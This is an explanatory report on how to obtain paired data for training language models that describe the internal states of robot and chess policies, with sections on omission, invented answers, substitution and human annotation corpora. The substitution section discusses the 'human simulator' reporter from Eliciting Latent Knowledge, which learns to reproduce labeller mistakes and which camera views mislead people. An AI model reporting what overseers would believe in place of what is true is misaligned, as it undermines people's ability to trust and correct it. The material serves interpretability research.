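# Sources of paired training data for translating policy states into natural language

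## What a translator learns from, and how its training text can mislead it

In machine learning, a policy is a trained network that chooses actions from observations. Policies steer robot arms, play chess and place orders on exchanges. To choose an action, a policy computes a large set of numbers, called its internal state, which contains the information it has extracted from its situation so far. A translator is a language model that takes this internal state as input and describes it in words or answers a question about it. Developers train a translator on pairs of an internal state, h, and a description, d. The source of d largely determines what the translator can report and what it gets wrong.

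A robot arm that has to pick up a bowl and put it on a plate might be controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network built on a model of images and text. This policy receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. At each time step, every layer produces one vector for each patch of the image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. The vectors from one chosen layer at one step make up h. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) study a task of this kind in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, and explain why the meaning of h can't be read from its individual coordinates. A policy represents more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several quantities and each quantity is spread over several coordinates.

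Their example also shows why a translator would be useful. When the gripper closes short of the bowl, an observer cannot tell from the recording whether the policy represented the bowl in the wrong place or started closing the gripper too early. The answer, if it exists anywhere, is in h.

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator for the chess engine Lc0. The engine stays unchanged, and a small three-layer network turns 1,024 numbers from its second-to-last layer into 32 vectors, each the size a language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors alongside its ordinary prompt.

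Neither Lc0 nor the arm's policy produces sentences about its position. Some VLAs output their actions as language-model tokens, but those tokens represent movements. So a person, a simulator program or another language model has to supply d, normally based on the episode, meaning what happened on the table or the board. Giving a human labeller the vectors as well would not help much, since a reader can't interpret thousands of unlabelled numbers.

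Paired data is easier to get for translators of language models, because text surrounds every internal state. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about another model's activations (its internal state). Their training conversations begin with an instruction to adopt some persona or constraint, and a language model that can see this instruction writes the answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added a task that needs no labeller, in which the translator is given activations from a passage and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Any text can supply such pairs, and the full training set held about a million examples. The arm has no comparable source of pairs, because h comes between a camera image and a motor command, and the only text, the instruction, stays the same for the whole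 episode.

### What cross-entropy training rewards

During training the translator receives h and assigns a probability to each word of d, given the words before it. Multiplied together, these give q(d | h), the probability that the translator puts on the whole description. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

L = −E[ log q(d | h) ]

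To find what minimises L, hold one state h fixed. Among the pairs that contain it, each description d turns up with some frequency p(d | h), and the average loss on those pairs splits in two:

−Σ p(d | h) log q(d | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how much the descriptions of this state vary among themselves, and no amount of training changes it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the translator's probabilities lie from the actual frequencies. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The loss is therefore lowest when q(d | h) = p(d | h). If 70% of the descriptions attached to a certain state read "the gripper is about to grasp the bowl" and 30% read "the arm moves down", the ideal translator gives them 0.7 and 0.3. (In practice a state almost never recurs exactly, and the network generalises across similar ones.)

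So the translator learns which texts accompany a state. That would amount to learning what the state means if the source had written each text by consulting the state, but the source consulted something else. Call that something v, for view: a video, a table of object positions, a log of motor commands. Once v is fixed, h has no further influence on the text, which gives

p(d | h) = Σ p(v | h) · p(d | v)

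with the sum running over all possible views. The ideal translator, in other words, infers from h what the source probably had in view, and then produces what the source would have written about it. Three kinds of error follow from this, and none of them requires a careless labeller or a shortage of data.

### Omission

If no description in the training set mentions colour, p(d | v) is zero for every text containing a colour word, whatever the view shows. The ideal translator therefore never reports colour, which is an error of omission. The state h may still encode the colour, and probably does if the arm was told to fetch the red bowl from among several and went to the right one. A real translator starts as a general language model, so it has the word "red" in its vocabulary, but training has not linked the word to anything in h. Testing on held-out pairs doesn't expose the gap, because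 their descriptions come from the same source and leave out the same things.

People usually mention colour when they write descriptions, but they rarely state spatial relations, negations or order in time. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched large collections of image captions for what their writers leave out. In LAION, a web-scale collection, the word "black" occurs in 3.2% of captions, while usable statements of spatial relations make up an estimated 0.1%, negations 0.1% and statements about order in time 0.2%. The explanation, which comes from the study of conversation, is that people do not state what seems obvious or irrelevant, so they describe a cat to the left of a dog as "a cat and a dog". This is a problem for the arm because an engineer wants facts of this kind, such as "the gripper is left of the bowl" and "the gripper is not touching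 the bowl yet".

Open-source models of images and text scored on average 54 points below people on questions about space, time, counting and negation, and the trend suggested that more data or bigger models were unlikely to close the gap. Changing the annotators' instructions worked better. On the same images, some instructions produced two to three times as many spatial and counting statements as others. These experiments used captions for pictures, not for internal states, but the same problem applies to both, because a model cannot learn to report what its training text leaves out.

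A simulator omits facts more rigidly, since it labels only those on a list. Ahmed and colleagues chose such a list before they examined any activations. Their system attaches the listed concepts to internal features of the policy, and a language model writes a note on each failed episode using only those concepts. For OpenVLA, one of the robot policies they studied, the language model identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. A mechanical rule given the same record did about as well, and they attribute the limit to the task phases the list covers.

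### Filling in

In the reverse case, the descriptions mention colour but h does not encode it, perhaps because colour never mattered to the task. If 90% of the bowls in the training episodes are red and 10% are blue, the translator does best by assigning probability 0.9 to "red" and 0.1 to "blue" for every state. If it outputs the more likely word, it outputs "red" every time, scoring 90% on episodes like those in training and 50% on a test with equal numbers of red and blue bowls. Drawing words at random from its probabilities would give 82% and 50%, respectively.

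This is filling in, and the 90% figure is misleading because it looks like proof that the translator has found colour in h. No training description reads "a bowl of unknown colour", so the loss penalises answers that say the colour is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues report the same problem with their oracles, which were not trained to express uncertainty and often answer when their confidence is low. Correlations make the problem harder to spot. If red bowls are mostly in kitchens and h encodes the kitchen, the translator's colour answers will vary with the room, making it look even more as if it detects colour.

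Models that describe images make errors similar to the one in the bowl example. *CounterCount* (2026) pairs ordinary synthetic pictures with altered ones that show an unusual number of some part. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, and most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. Unlike in the bowl example, the models' input did contain the right answer, and steering their attention towards the relevant region of the picture moved their answers towards the right count. Habits learned in training can evidently override information that is present, as well as fill in for information that is missing.

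Activation oracles show the same thing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that some oracles answer "No" to many yes-or-no questions regardless of content. Accuracy on one such task, detecting sycophancy, was 50%, no better than chance. Yet the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases quite well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

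They also attribute invented answers partly to the training pairs. The LatentQA questions ask for details of a prompt that the activations may not hold, which could teach a translator to guess. In their replacement set, a language model splits a stretch of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the activations of the first. This swap alone raised the overall score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310 (adjusted so that chance is zero), the largest gain from any single change they made. For the arm, the equivalent would be to leave colour out of the descriptions unless there is reason to think the policy encodes it. However, whether a question can be answered from the activations is still only the label writer's opinion, and the improved oracles still often invent things.

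Filler can also come from what the translator learned as a language model, not only from the pairs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained with LatentQA on factual questions, with access to another copy's activations, and it averaged 64%. The same model without that training, given only the original input text, also averaged 64%. When the translator held facts that the target model lacked, it used those facts in its answers. Unsupported content also appears without the question-and-answer format. Natural language autoencoders learn by reconstructing the state from the text, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that more than three quarters of their assertions lacked support in the source text or contradicted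 it.

### Substitution

Suppose now that the descriptions give the bowl's position, read from the simulator, and that h always encodes a point 3 cm to the left of it. Every pair then matches a state that encodes the wrong position with a text that gives the right one, so the translator with the lowest loss learns to shift the position 3 cm to the right. Its descriptions of the bowl are true, but an engineer who wants to know why the gripper keeps missing the bowl will find no trace of the policy's error in them. This failure is called substitution, because the translator reports the world, or the labeller's belief about it, in place of what the policy represents. If the errors vary at random, the translator cannot correct them as exactly, but it still outputs its best guess at the true position.

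A robot policy can reach for the place where an object usually stands even when the object is not there. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the arm still went through the grasp at the bottle's usual position. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs closed almost exclusively where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. A simulator label giving the object's new position would be correct in all of these episodes, but in most of them it would misdescribe what was driving the arm.

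A label giving the object's true place would not always be wrong about h, however. In π0.5, attention from the object's name to the image followed the object to its new place. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which the instruction acts through the image, reaches to the moved object fell from 29 in 200, on a stricter count, to none. Blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised them to 64. Both the object's true place and a pull towards its old one therefore influence this policy, and a description that gives only the true place omits the pull. In the older policy π0, attention did not follow the object and neither block produced any reaches to it, so the same label would be less accurate.

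In the original scenes, the object is in its usual place, and π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 episodes even with the direct route blocked. Pairs collected from ordinary, successful episodes therefore fit "the bowl is here" and "bowls are usually here" equally well. Telling these apart takes tests in which the policy's state doesn't match the world.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, before any such translator for robots existed. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, and a "reporter" trained on human judgements of video to answer questions about the vault. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the system's inferences into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers and have the same loss where people judge correctly,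 but the human simulator has lower loss where a labeller makes a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake.

The scenario is hypothetical and involves far more capable systems, but the argument applies whenever a labeller works from the video. The sum over views given earlier is the human simulator written as a formula. If a camera angle hides the gap between gripper and bowl, people will write "the bowl is grasped" for those frames. Since h also encodes what the camera shows, the translator can learn which angles mislead people.

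Even a true and well-founded label can attribute to a policy something it never computed. Anthropic's summary of the work on activation oracles gives the example of a language model that has registered several clues to a user's nationality without combining them into "Irish". An oracle trained on user traits may combine them itself. Similarly, a translator could calculate from the bowl's position in h that the bowl is out of reach, even though the policy never did. As one precaution, when the internal feature for a grasp stays inactive, Ahmed and colleagues record only that the policy did not represent a grasp, and make no claim about the bowl.

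### What each source has in view

How vulnerable a translator is to these errors depends on v, which varies by source. The right-hand column gives made-up descriptions for one moment, just before the gripper closes short of the bowl.

| Source of the description | What it had in view | Possible description |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Video of the episode, often with the outcome already known | "The arm reaches for the bowl and misses." |
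| A simulator | The true condition of the scene: exact positions and contacts | "The gripper is 4 cm from the bowl. The bowl is not grasped." |
| The policy's next action | The motor command that followed h | "The gripper will close." |
| A language model | Whatever its prompt contains, such as images, simulator facts or a log of actions | "The arm is closing too early." |
| A matching objective | For reconstruction, h itself; for contrastive training, text that another source wrote about the episode | Any text that helps to tell this state from others |

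## Deciding what the descriptions should be about and which states to record

Before collecting text, a developer has to choose what the text should describe, because a single moment of an episode has several correct descriptions. Suppose a robot arm has lowered its open gripper over a bowl, with its fingers on either side of the rim, and the next motor command will close the gripper.

| Subject | Possible description | What would confirm it |
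|---|---|---|
| The surroundings | "The rim of the bowl is between the open fingers." | The positions of objects in the scene |
| The behaviour so far | "The arm moved over the bowl and came down." | The recording up to this step |
| The next action | "The gripper will close." | The next motor command |
| The reason | "The gripper will close because the policy represents the rim as between the fingers." | An experiment that changes h |

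If a training set mixes these without any cue, the translator's answers will mix them too. Each pair therefore needs a question, such as "What will the gripper do next?". *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) trains a model called QUEEN this way to read a chess network from the Lc0 family. Some of the questions are about the current board, and others are about the board after a given sequence of one to eight moves. To answer a question about a later board, the translator has to work out the new position itself, so a correct answer does not show that the chess network had looked ahead.

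Descriptions of the past may include events that the policy's state doesn't encode. OpenVLA receives only the current camera image and the instruction at each step, so h can contain information about the past only as far as the image reveals it. If the gripper looks the same above the bowl on a first attempt and on a second, the label "the arm tries again" would teach the translator to guess. MIND, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, keeps the history outside the policy, as running averages of each feature's activity over 4, 16 and 64 frames.

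The next action can be described by its object ("the arm is moving to the bowl") or by its destination in space. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it performed another. π0.5 then followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, although its camera showed the second scene. On a physical arm, they also moved the original object 10–15 cm, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The inserted activations came from the last two layers of the action expert, the part of π0.5 that generates movements. Those layers seem to encode a destination, so "moving to the bowl" would misdescribe them even when the arm reaches the bowl. The effect was weaker in SmolVLA (52%) and GR00T N1.5 (57%).

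Reasons are the hardest to label because a plausible reason may have no effect on the behaviour. An obvious label for the bowl task is "the arm goes to the bowl because the instruction asks for it". Grant and colleagues used each policy's late layers to identify the type of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was instructed not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 episodes.

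A label that gives a reason therefore needs an experiment to support it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. One feature of π0.5 is normally active when the gripper is above its target. When they strengthened it, the arm hovered over the object without grasping it. MIND offers an easier substitute, which combines a state concept with a decision concept. If the feature for "the gripper will close" is active while the feature for "the gripper is near the bowl" is not, MIND reports an early decision to close. That describes a pattern in h, but the pattern alone does not prove what caused the gripper to close.

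### Where to read the state

LLAMIA, the chess translator of Harini and colleagues, reads a single vector from block 14 of the engine's 15 blocks and projects it into 32 vectors, a number they chose because performance levelled off there. They chose block 14 because it gave the lowest error on held-out positions in the first stage of training, where the language model had to name the engine's move. Such a test favours blocks that are good for predicting moves, and a translator meant to describe the board might do better with another block.

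QUEEN reads all 15 layers of its chess network and keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. Its language model has cross-attention blocks before 15 of its 36 layers. At each word, each block compares the language model's current vector with the 64 square vectors from one layer of the chess network and adds a weighted mixture of them to that vector. QUEEN therefore has access to 15 × 64 × 1,024 numbers per position, 960 times LLAMIA's 1,024.

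Wider access reduces omission, but it makes it harder to tell whether a description reflects what the policy computed or what the translator inferred. Early layers are still close to the input, so a translator can recover the scene from them and infer the rest itself. On a physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues used simple classifiers to recover the listed concepts from the backbone of an untrained copy of π0.5. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.87, against 0.998 for the trained backbone. Much of the information is already in the backbone's input, which includes the image and the joint readings. In the untrained action expert, the median was 0.51, about chance.

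MIND reads activations at single token positions, in a layer near the middle of OpenVLA. It looks for a state concept, such as "the bowl is grasped", at the last word of the instruction and at the first action position, and for a decision concept, such as "the gripper will close", at the action position that produces that command. π0.5 also requires choosing which step to record, because its action expert starts from random noise and refines it into an action over ten steps, each with its own activations. At the last step on the physical robot, 57–59% of the variance in the activations was a copy of the action. A translator reading activations from that step could report the next action correctly but reveal little about how the policy arrived at it.

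In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose layers by replacing the activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and checking whether the robot could still do its tasks. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction kept 99.9% of the variance, but success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can make it pick the wrong one. A compressed version of h can therefore keep almost all the variance and still lose information the policy needs to act.

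### The dispute over averaging

Swann and colleagues averaged all the vectors in each time step, partly to save storage, since keeping every token of one layer for 2,000 episodes would have taken about 3.5 terabytes. They also argue that a time step is the natural unit of robot behaviour and that single image patches carry little meaning. They then sorted the features into general ones, which respond to an event such as a grasp in many scenes, and memorised ones, which are tied to particular episodes or scenes. Between 89% and more than 99% of the features were memorised, depending on the policy and its training data. If h mostly identifies the episode, a translator can score well by recognising the episode and reproducing its description.

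Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, because averaging nearly 800 vectors shrinks each position's contribution by a factor of nearly 800. When they fitted autoencoders to each token separately and kept only names that held on new episodes, they found many general features. However, they also used a longer list of features and replaced the human labeller with a fixed rule, and they ran no ablation that changed only the averaging.

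Swann and colleagues tried a version without full averaging, but its features were harder to interpret, and fewer than ten per layer were general. That version still merged the patches of each camera image, so it is not a clean test either. They acknowledge that their classifier, fitted to 30 hand-labelled features, undercounts general ones. For example, it classed a feature for the arm's starting pose as memorised because the feature came on only once per episode, even though it did so in 73% of episodes.

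Grant and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing a policy's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder, fitted to either single tokens or averages, and measuring how often the robot succeeded. With averages, success was 3% for π0.5 and 7% for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 81% and 80% with single tokens. SmolVLA hardly changed, and X-VLA improved from 51% with single tokens to 80% with averages. The drop in OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when they added the reconstruction to the activations as a residual instead of overwriting them, so averaging was not the only cause.

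It is still unclear how many features are memorised, because Grant and colleagues did not count them. Ahmed and colleagues' explanation is plausible but untested. Storing the positions separately is safer for a developer recording states, because they can't be recovered from their average. Storing only the few positions that MIND uses for its concepts would avoid most of the extra storage.

### Matching descriptions to time steps

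Captioning a 200-step episode with "the arm picks up the bowl and puts it on the plate" gives 200 different states the same label. The translator then minimises its loss by producing that sentence for every state, and learns nothing about whether the gripper is open, closed or empty. It also hardly has to use the policy's computation, because the policy's inputs include an instruction with nearly the same words.

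Grant and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained autoencoders to encode neighbouring steps similarly. The codes for adjacent steps became almost identical (their cosine similarity rose from 0.86 to 0.997, where 1 means the same direction), and success fell for every policy they tested.

One remedy is to cut the episode into segments. Jin and colleagues do this by finding the smallest set of points on the gripper's path such that straight lines between them stay within a set distance of the path. They treat these points as keyframes and group those from repeated runs of a task by camera view, arm position, gripper status and progress through the episode. Position alone would not be enough, because a grasp and a release can happen in almost the same place. For OpenVLA, a vision-language model gives each group a short phrase.

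This procedure misses events that leave the gripper's path unchanged, such as a bowl slipping out of the fingers. It also discards any group that occurs in less than half of a task's episodes, which removes one-off events that an engineer investigating failures would want to ask about.

A phrase attached to a keyframe is true only for a short window around it. Within such windows, Jin and colleagues compare each feature's activity with a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. Labels can follow the same patterns. "The fingers touch the bowl" is true for a few steps, while "the bowl is grasped" becomes true at one step and stays true until the release. π0.5 seems to represent both types of fact, because Swann and colleagues found one feature that activates at the grasp and again at the placement, and another that is active while the arm carries the object.

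States recorded just before and after a change make particularly useful pairs. The states on either side of a grasp are similar in most other respects, so if one is labeled "not grasped" and the other "grasped", the translator has to learn what in h changes with the grasp. The exact step at which the change happens is often uncertain. On their physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues left a label blank wherever a measurement error could have flipped it, and counted an object as carried only once it had risen at least 5 cm.

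Many VLAs also compute several actions at once. In Swann and colleagues' simulations, π0.5 predicted 50 steps and carried out five before computing again, so a 200-step episode has only 40 internal states. Each description has to refer to the steps its state controlled. Chess is simpler because every move produces a new position. LLAMIA can read the engine again after each move, including hypothetical ones.

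### Which episodes to record

Ordinary successful runs contain few of the states that people will ask about. π0.5 rarely failed in simulation, so Ahmed and colleagues moved objects by up to about 12 cm and turned them by up to 45°, which made 30% of attempts fail. Recordings also need to continue after the failure begins. On the physical robot, the operator stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, and only 9–14% of the frames in failed attempts showed the failure. In the OpenVLA simulations, which ran to the step limit, 64–66% did. The early frames of a failed episode may be normal, so the label "the arm is failing" should not cover the whole recording.

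Training data that covers rare states needs to come from varied sources. In its first stage of training, LLAMIA uses positions from the engine's games against itself, which probably include few of the blunders that beginners make. For later training, Bhaskar and colleagues use human games, puzzles and QUEEN's games against the chess program Stockfish.

Robot developers face a similar choice between recording states from demonstrations and from the policy's own runs. Swann and colleagues recorded activations on demonstrations from the policy's training data, while Jin and colleagues recorded 50 of the policy's own runs per task. A person chose the movements in a demonstration, so the next command in the log may differ from what the policy would have done. A label for the next action therefore has to come from the policy's output. The policy has also trained on such data, which may partly explain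 why so many features looked memorised. In its own runs, the policy makes small errors that lead it into states no demonstrator visited.

Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies of the training states into the test set. Each episode must therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set, and some tasks should appear only in the test set. For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues trained on nine tasks from twelve starting arrangements and tested on eight other arrangements and a tenth task. Even a new task may take place in a familiar scene, since the 40 tasks in the LIBERO simulations share about 20 visual environments. Harini and colleagues excluded all test positions from every stage of LLAMIA's training. Training and test positions can still be only one move apart, so each game also needs to be kept entirely within one set.

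### Whether the policy stays frozen

Like LLAMIA's engine, QUEEN's chess network stays frozen while the translator is trained. The loss can then fall only if the translator gets better at translating h. If training can also change the policy, the loss may fall because h has changed to fit the text.

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, do this on purpose. Some VLAs write out about 250 tokens of reasoning before they move, which is too slow for real-time control. Fast-ThinkAct replaces this text with a handful of vectors, z, produced by a planner. A teacher model writes several chains of reasoning for the same situation, and a reward identifies the best, τ⁺, and the worst, τ⁻. A language model called the verbalizer reads z, and training minimises

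L = −E[ log σ( β ( log [p(τ⁺ | z) / p_ref(τ⁺)] − log [p(τ⁻ | z) / p_ref(τ⁻)] ) ) ]

Here p is the probability the verbalizer gives to a text, p_ref is its probability without z, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1 sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when z raises the probability of the good reasoning more than that of the bad. Because training adjusts the planner as well as the verbalizer, z comes to encode the kind of text the teacher writes.

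The planner is then frozen while a separate action model learns to move the robot, and the verbalizer becomes optional. The action model receives internal vectors from a few tokens that follow z and predict points along the robot's path, but it does not receive z itself. The verbalizer could therefore describe z accurately and still leave out information the action model uses to move the arm.

For a new robot, this may be a good tradeoff, because the planner learns to represent the information used in the descriptions. It does not help an engineer find out why an existing arm keeps missing the bowl, because the training produces a different policy, which may miss for another reason or not at all. Ordinary fine-tuning causes a milder version of this problem. It changes h, so pairs recorded from the old policy may not fit the new one.

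## Collecting descriptions from people

Some developers paid annotators to watch a recording and write what they saw, some had players explain their own moves aloud, and others collected commentary that chess players had already published. All of these people described what was on the screen and could not see a policy's internal state, so when they gave a reason, it was one a person would have had. Much of this work dates from 2017 to 2020, and the developers mostly wanted to train better policies or produce explanations that users like. The work is still useful as a record of what people write when asked to describe behaviour.

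### Describing a recording

For *PixL2R*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) collected descriptions of a simulated robot arm doing 13 tasks, such as turning a tap or closing a window. They made 100 scenes for each task, each with the relevant object and a varying number of others at random places on a table. They trained a policy for each scene and recorded one video of it completing the task, which gave 1,300 videos with a median length of 131 frames.

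Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the descriptions. Each worker first read the instructions and saw an example video with a possible description. To continue, they had to pass a test by choosing among four descriptions of another video. They then described five videos, each showing a different task, and a simple length filter removed clearly bad answers. Because the simulator's objects were crude shapes, workers also saw a chart that matched each shape to pictures of the real object, which suggested a name without supplying the word. Some workers still described the shape, writing "red box" instead of "toaster".

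The workers wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task, with a vocabulary of 264 words. Most mention only the object the arm handles, so a description written for one scene also fits the other 99 scenes of the same task. Goyal and colleagues took advantage of this. In principle, 520 sentences and 1,300 videos make 52,000 pairs. But the sentences are interchangeable only because the workers left out everything that distinguishes one scene from another, including where the object stood, what was next to it and how the arm approached. A translator trained on these pairs could learn little more than how to name the task.

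Goyal and colleagues trained a network to score how well a video matches a description, and used the score as an extra reward for new policies. With this reward, policies completed their task 126.9 times on average during training, compared with 79.4 times without it. The average was no lower when the network ignored word order (138.3) or used only the latest frame of the video (133.5). These results suggest that the descriptions record an outcome, which is enough for a reward but would give a translator almost no information about the hundred or so frames that came before.

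Workers also wrote false descriptions. The published samples for one task include both "Close the door" and "Open the door", and those for another include both "Push peg in to hole" and "Push the green button". A translator that minimises its loss would output each sentence as often as workers wrote it, even though the arm did only one of the two things in each task.

The choice of scenes can also mislead a model. If a door appears only in videos where the arm uses it, a model can learn to connect the word "door" with a door being present rather than with the arm using it. Goyal and colleagues guarded against this by pairing videos with descriptions of other objects in the same scene and training the network to reject those descriptions. Training data for a translator likewise needs many states in which an object is present but isn't the arm's target.

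#### Before and after

Annotators can also describe the difference between two states instead of a whole video. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach because instructions usually express a change and a single state of a complex scene is hard to describe concisely. Its system, TALAR, learns from triples of the state before, the state after and a sentence describing the change. One network compresses the two states into a short binary code. Another uses the code to help restore two masked words in the sentence, so training favours codes that contain the information the sentences mention. In a simulation with five coloured balls, one part of the code came to indicate that the blue ball was the destination of a move, and another part did the same for the purple ball.

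Although Pang and colleagues write that a person describes each pair of states, their experiment appears to have used templates. A trained policy produced 100,000 random ball movements, and the text came from 18 sentence patterns, which yield 1,440 sentences when applied to 80 instructions. The patterns include commands, statements and even questions, such as "Is the red ball right of the green ball?" TALAR is therefore good evidence for the format and tells us little about what annotators would write. (The component that its authors call a translator also works in the other direction, from sentences to codes.)

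Robotics researchers have applied a similar idea to unscripted behaviour. In *Grounding Language in Play* (2020), Lynch and Sermanet had people steer a simulated robot around a table of objects without a set task. Annotators then watched short clips of this play and wrote an instruction that would have led to what they saw. Less than 1% of the data needed such a label. An instruction written afterwards is more accurate than a plan written beforehand because it fits the behaviour in the clip even if the operator had something else in mind.

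The difficulty in training a translator is deciding which states to pair with each label. Suppose the arm reaches for the bowl and knocks over a cup. An annotator who has seen the whole clip may write "knock over the cup". If this label is paired with states from the start of the clip, the translator learns to report an intention that the policy never had. The label can reasonably be paired with states after the collision if it is reworded as "the cup has fallen over", since the camera shows this by then.

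### Thinking aloud

Players can give the reasons for their own moves, while an observer has to guess them. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) collected such reasons for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Twelve people recorded themselves playing and talking. They uploaded the videos to a transcription service and matched each remark to the move it explained, producing 225 pairs.

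This was far too little text to train a network on, so the researchers generalised the remarks into a grammar. Its rules take the state before a move, the move and the state afterwards, and produce a suitable sentence. The researchers used the grammar to generate text for every possible combination of these in the game. They set aside 20% of the examples for each rule as a test set and duplicated the rest until every rule had 1,000. They also blanked out 30% of the rows of each map to discourage memorisation. They then trained an encoder-decoder network, the standard design for machine translation at the time, to turn states and moves into sentences.

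To score an output, they found the most similar sentence that the grammar could produce and checked whether it came from the right rule. On three maps with different numbers of obstacles, the network was right 78%, 69% and 80% of the time. Always choosing the most common rule would have been right 17–20% of the time. The network had evidently learned the grammar, but the test did not measure how often its sentences matched what players would have said about a new situation.

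Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with a larger human corpus. They built a version of Frogger that collects explanations as follows:

1. A tutorial teaches the player how to play and how to explain a move.
2. After each move the game pauses for 10 seconds and the microphone turns on, so that the player can say why they made it. They can take more time or less.
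3. Speech recognition transcribes the explanation, and the player can correct the text. A button repeats the previous explanation when the player makes the same move again for the same reason.
4. After the game, the player steps through a replay of every move and can edit its explanation.

Sixty people produced more than 2,000 pairs in sessions of about 36 minutes, so each pair took roughly a minute. At that rate, people would need about 18,000 hours to produce a million examples, which is about how many Karvonen and colleagues used for their activation oracles.

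The pause ties each remark to one move, but it depends on a game with separate moves. Ehsan and colleagues leave open how to collect explanations during continuous movement without disturbing people too much. A robot arm can't easily stop after every motor command, although an annotator can pause a recording of the arm.

Nobody cleaned the text before training, so the network learned the speech recogniser's mistakes along with the players' reasons. One of its explanations includes the phrase "if the law goes to the right of the screen", in which "law" is presumably a mishearing of "log".

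#### Whose reasons are they?

Think-aloud text often gives reasons for actions. A typical output of the 2019 network explains a move to the right by pointing to the cars to the left and in front. People give reasons like this, but they are not always the real ones. The 2017 paper starts from the observation that people often lack access to the causes of their behaviour and make up something plausible when asked, and it aims for a system that does the same. It defines a rationalisation as what a person in control of the agent would probably say, and accepts that this may not reflect how the agent decided.

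The corpora are less suitable for training a translator than their size suggests. The networks received the layout of the game, the position of the frog and the latest move, so they described the environment state. The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each situation and has no hidden layers to read. In the 2019 rating study, even the moves the network explained came from human players.

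A developer could still use such a corpus by running a neural policy on the same situations, recording h, and discarding the pairs where the policy chose a different move from the player. In the remaining pairs, the player and the policy make the same move, but possibly for different reasons. For example, a player may jump right to avoid a truck, while the policy jumps right because that usually led to points in training.

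User ratings do not reveal the difference. Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions of their network. One received only a 7 × 7 window of squares around the frog, which was all the agent needed to play well, and the other received the whole board. When 65 people compared the two, the whole-board version inspired more confidence, by 48 votes to 15. People also preferred it for a robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) and for one that had done something unexpected (45 to 18). They liked its longer, more strategic explanations.

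Ehsan and Riedl (2020) point out in *Human-centered Explainable AI* that the version with the whole board can use information that the agent's algorithm does not consider, so its explanations may cite a truck that was outside the agent's view. Most raters wanted that version after a failure, when an engineer would most need to know what the agent had taken into account. In a separate study, 128 raters judged the explanations from both versions to be better than randomly chosen ones and worse than the best human ones. These ratings show that the explanations are plausible, but raters cannot tell whether they are true of the agent.

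Language models can now write fluent explanations without such a corpus, so the Frogger networks are mainly of historical interest. The collection procedure is still useful because it produces a separate explanation for each step and lets the speaker check that it matches the step.

### Commentary written for other readers

Much more text is available for chess, because players publish annotated games. In *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018) gathered 11,578 games from the forum GameKnot, with 298,008 moves and comments. The players wrote the comments, which average about 20 words. Such a corpus is easy to convert into training pairs, even if the comments are older than the network, because anyone can give a chess network the same positions and record its internal states.

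The comments cover whatever their writers chose to discuss. Jhamtani and colleagues labelled 1,000 of them by hand and used classifiers to sort the rest. The shares below are approximate because the classifiers were right in 65–90% of cases. They add up to more than 100% because a comment can belong to several categories. The last column gives a judgement about each category for this report's purpose.

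| Subject of the comment | Share | Could a chess network's state contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| What the move does | 31.4% | Yes, if the network represents the move and its effect |
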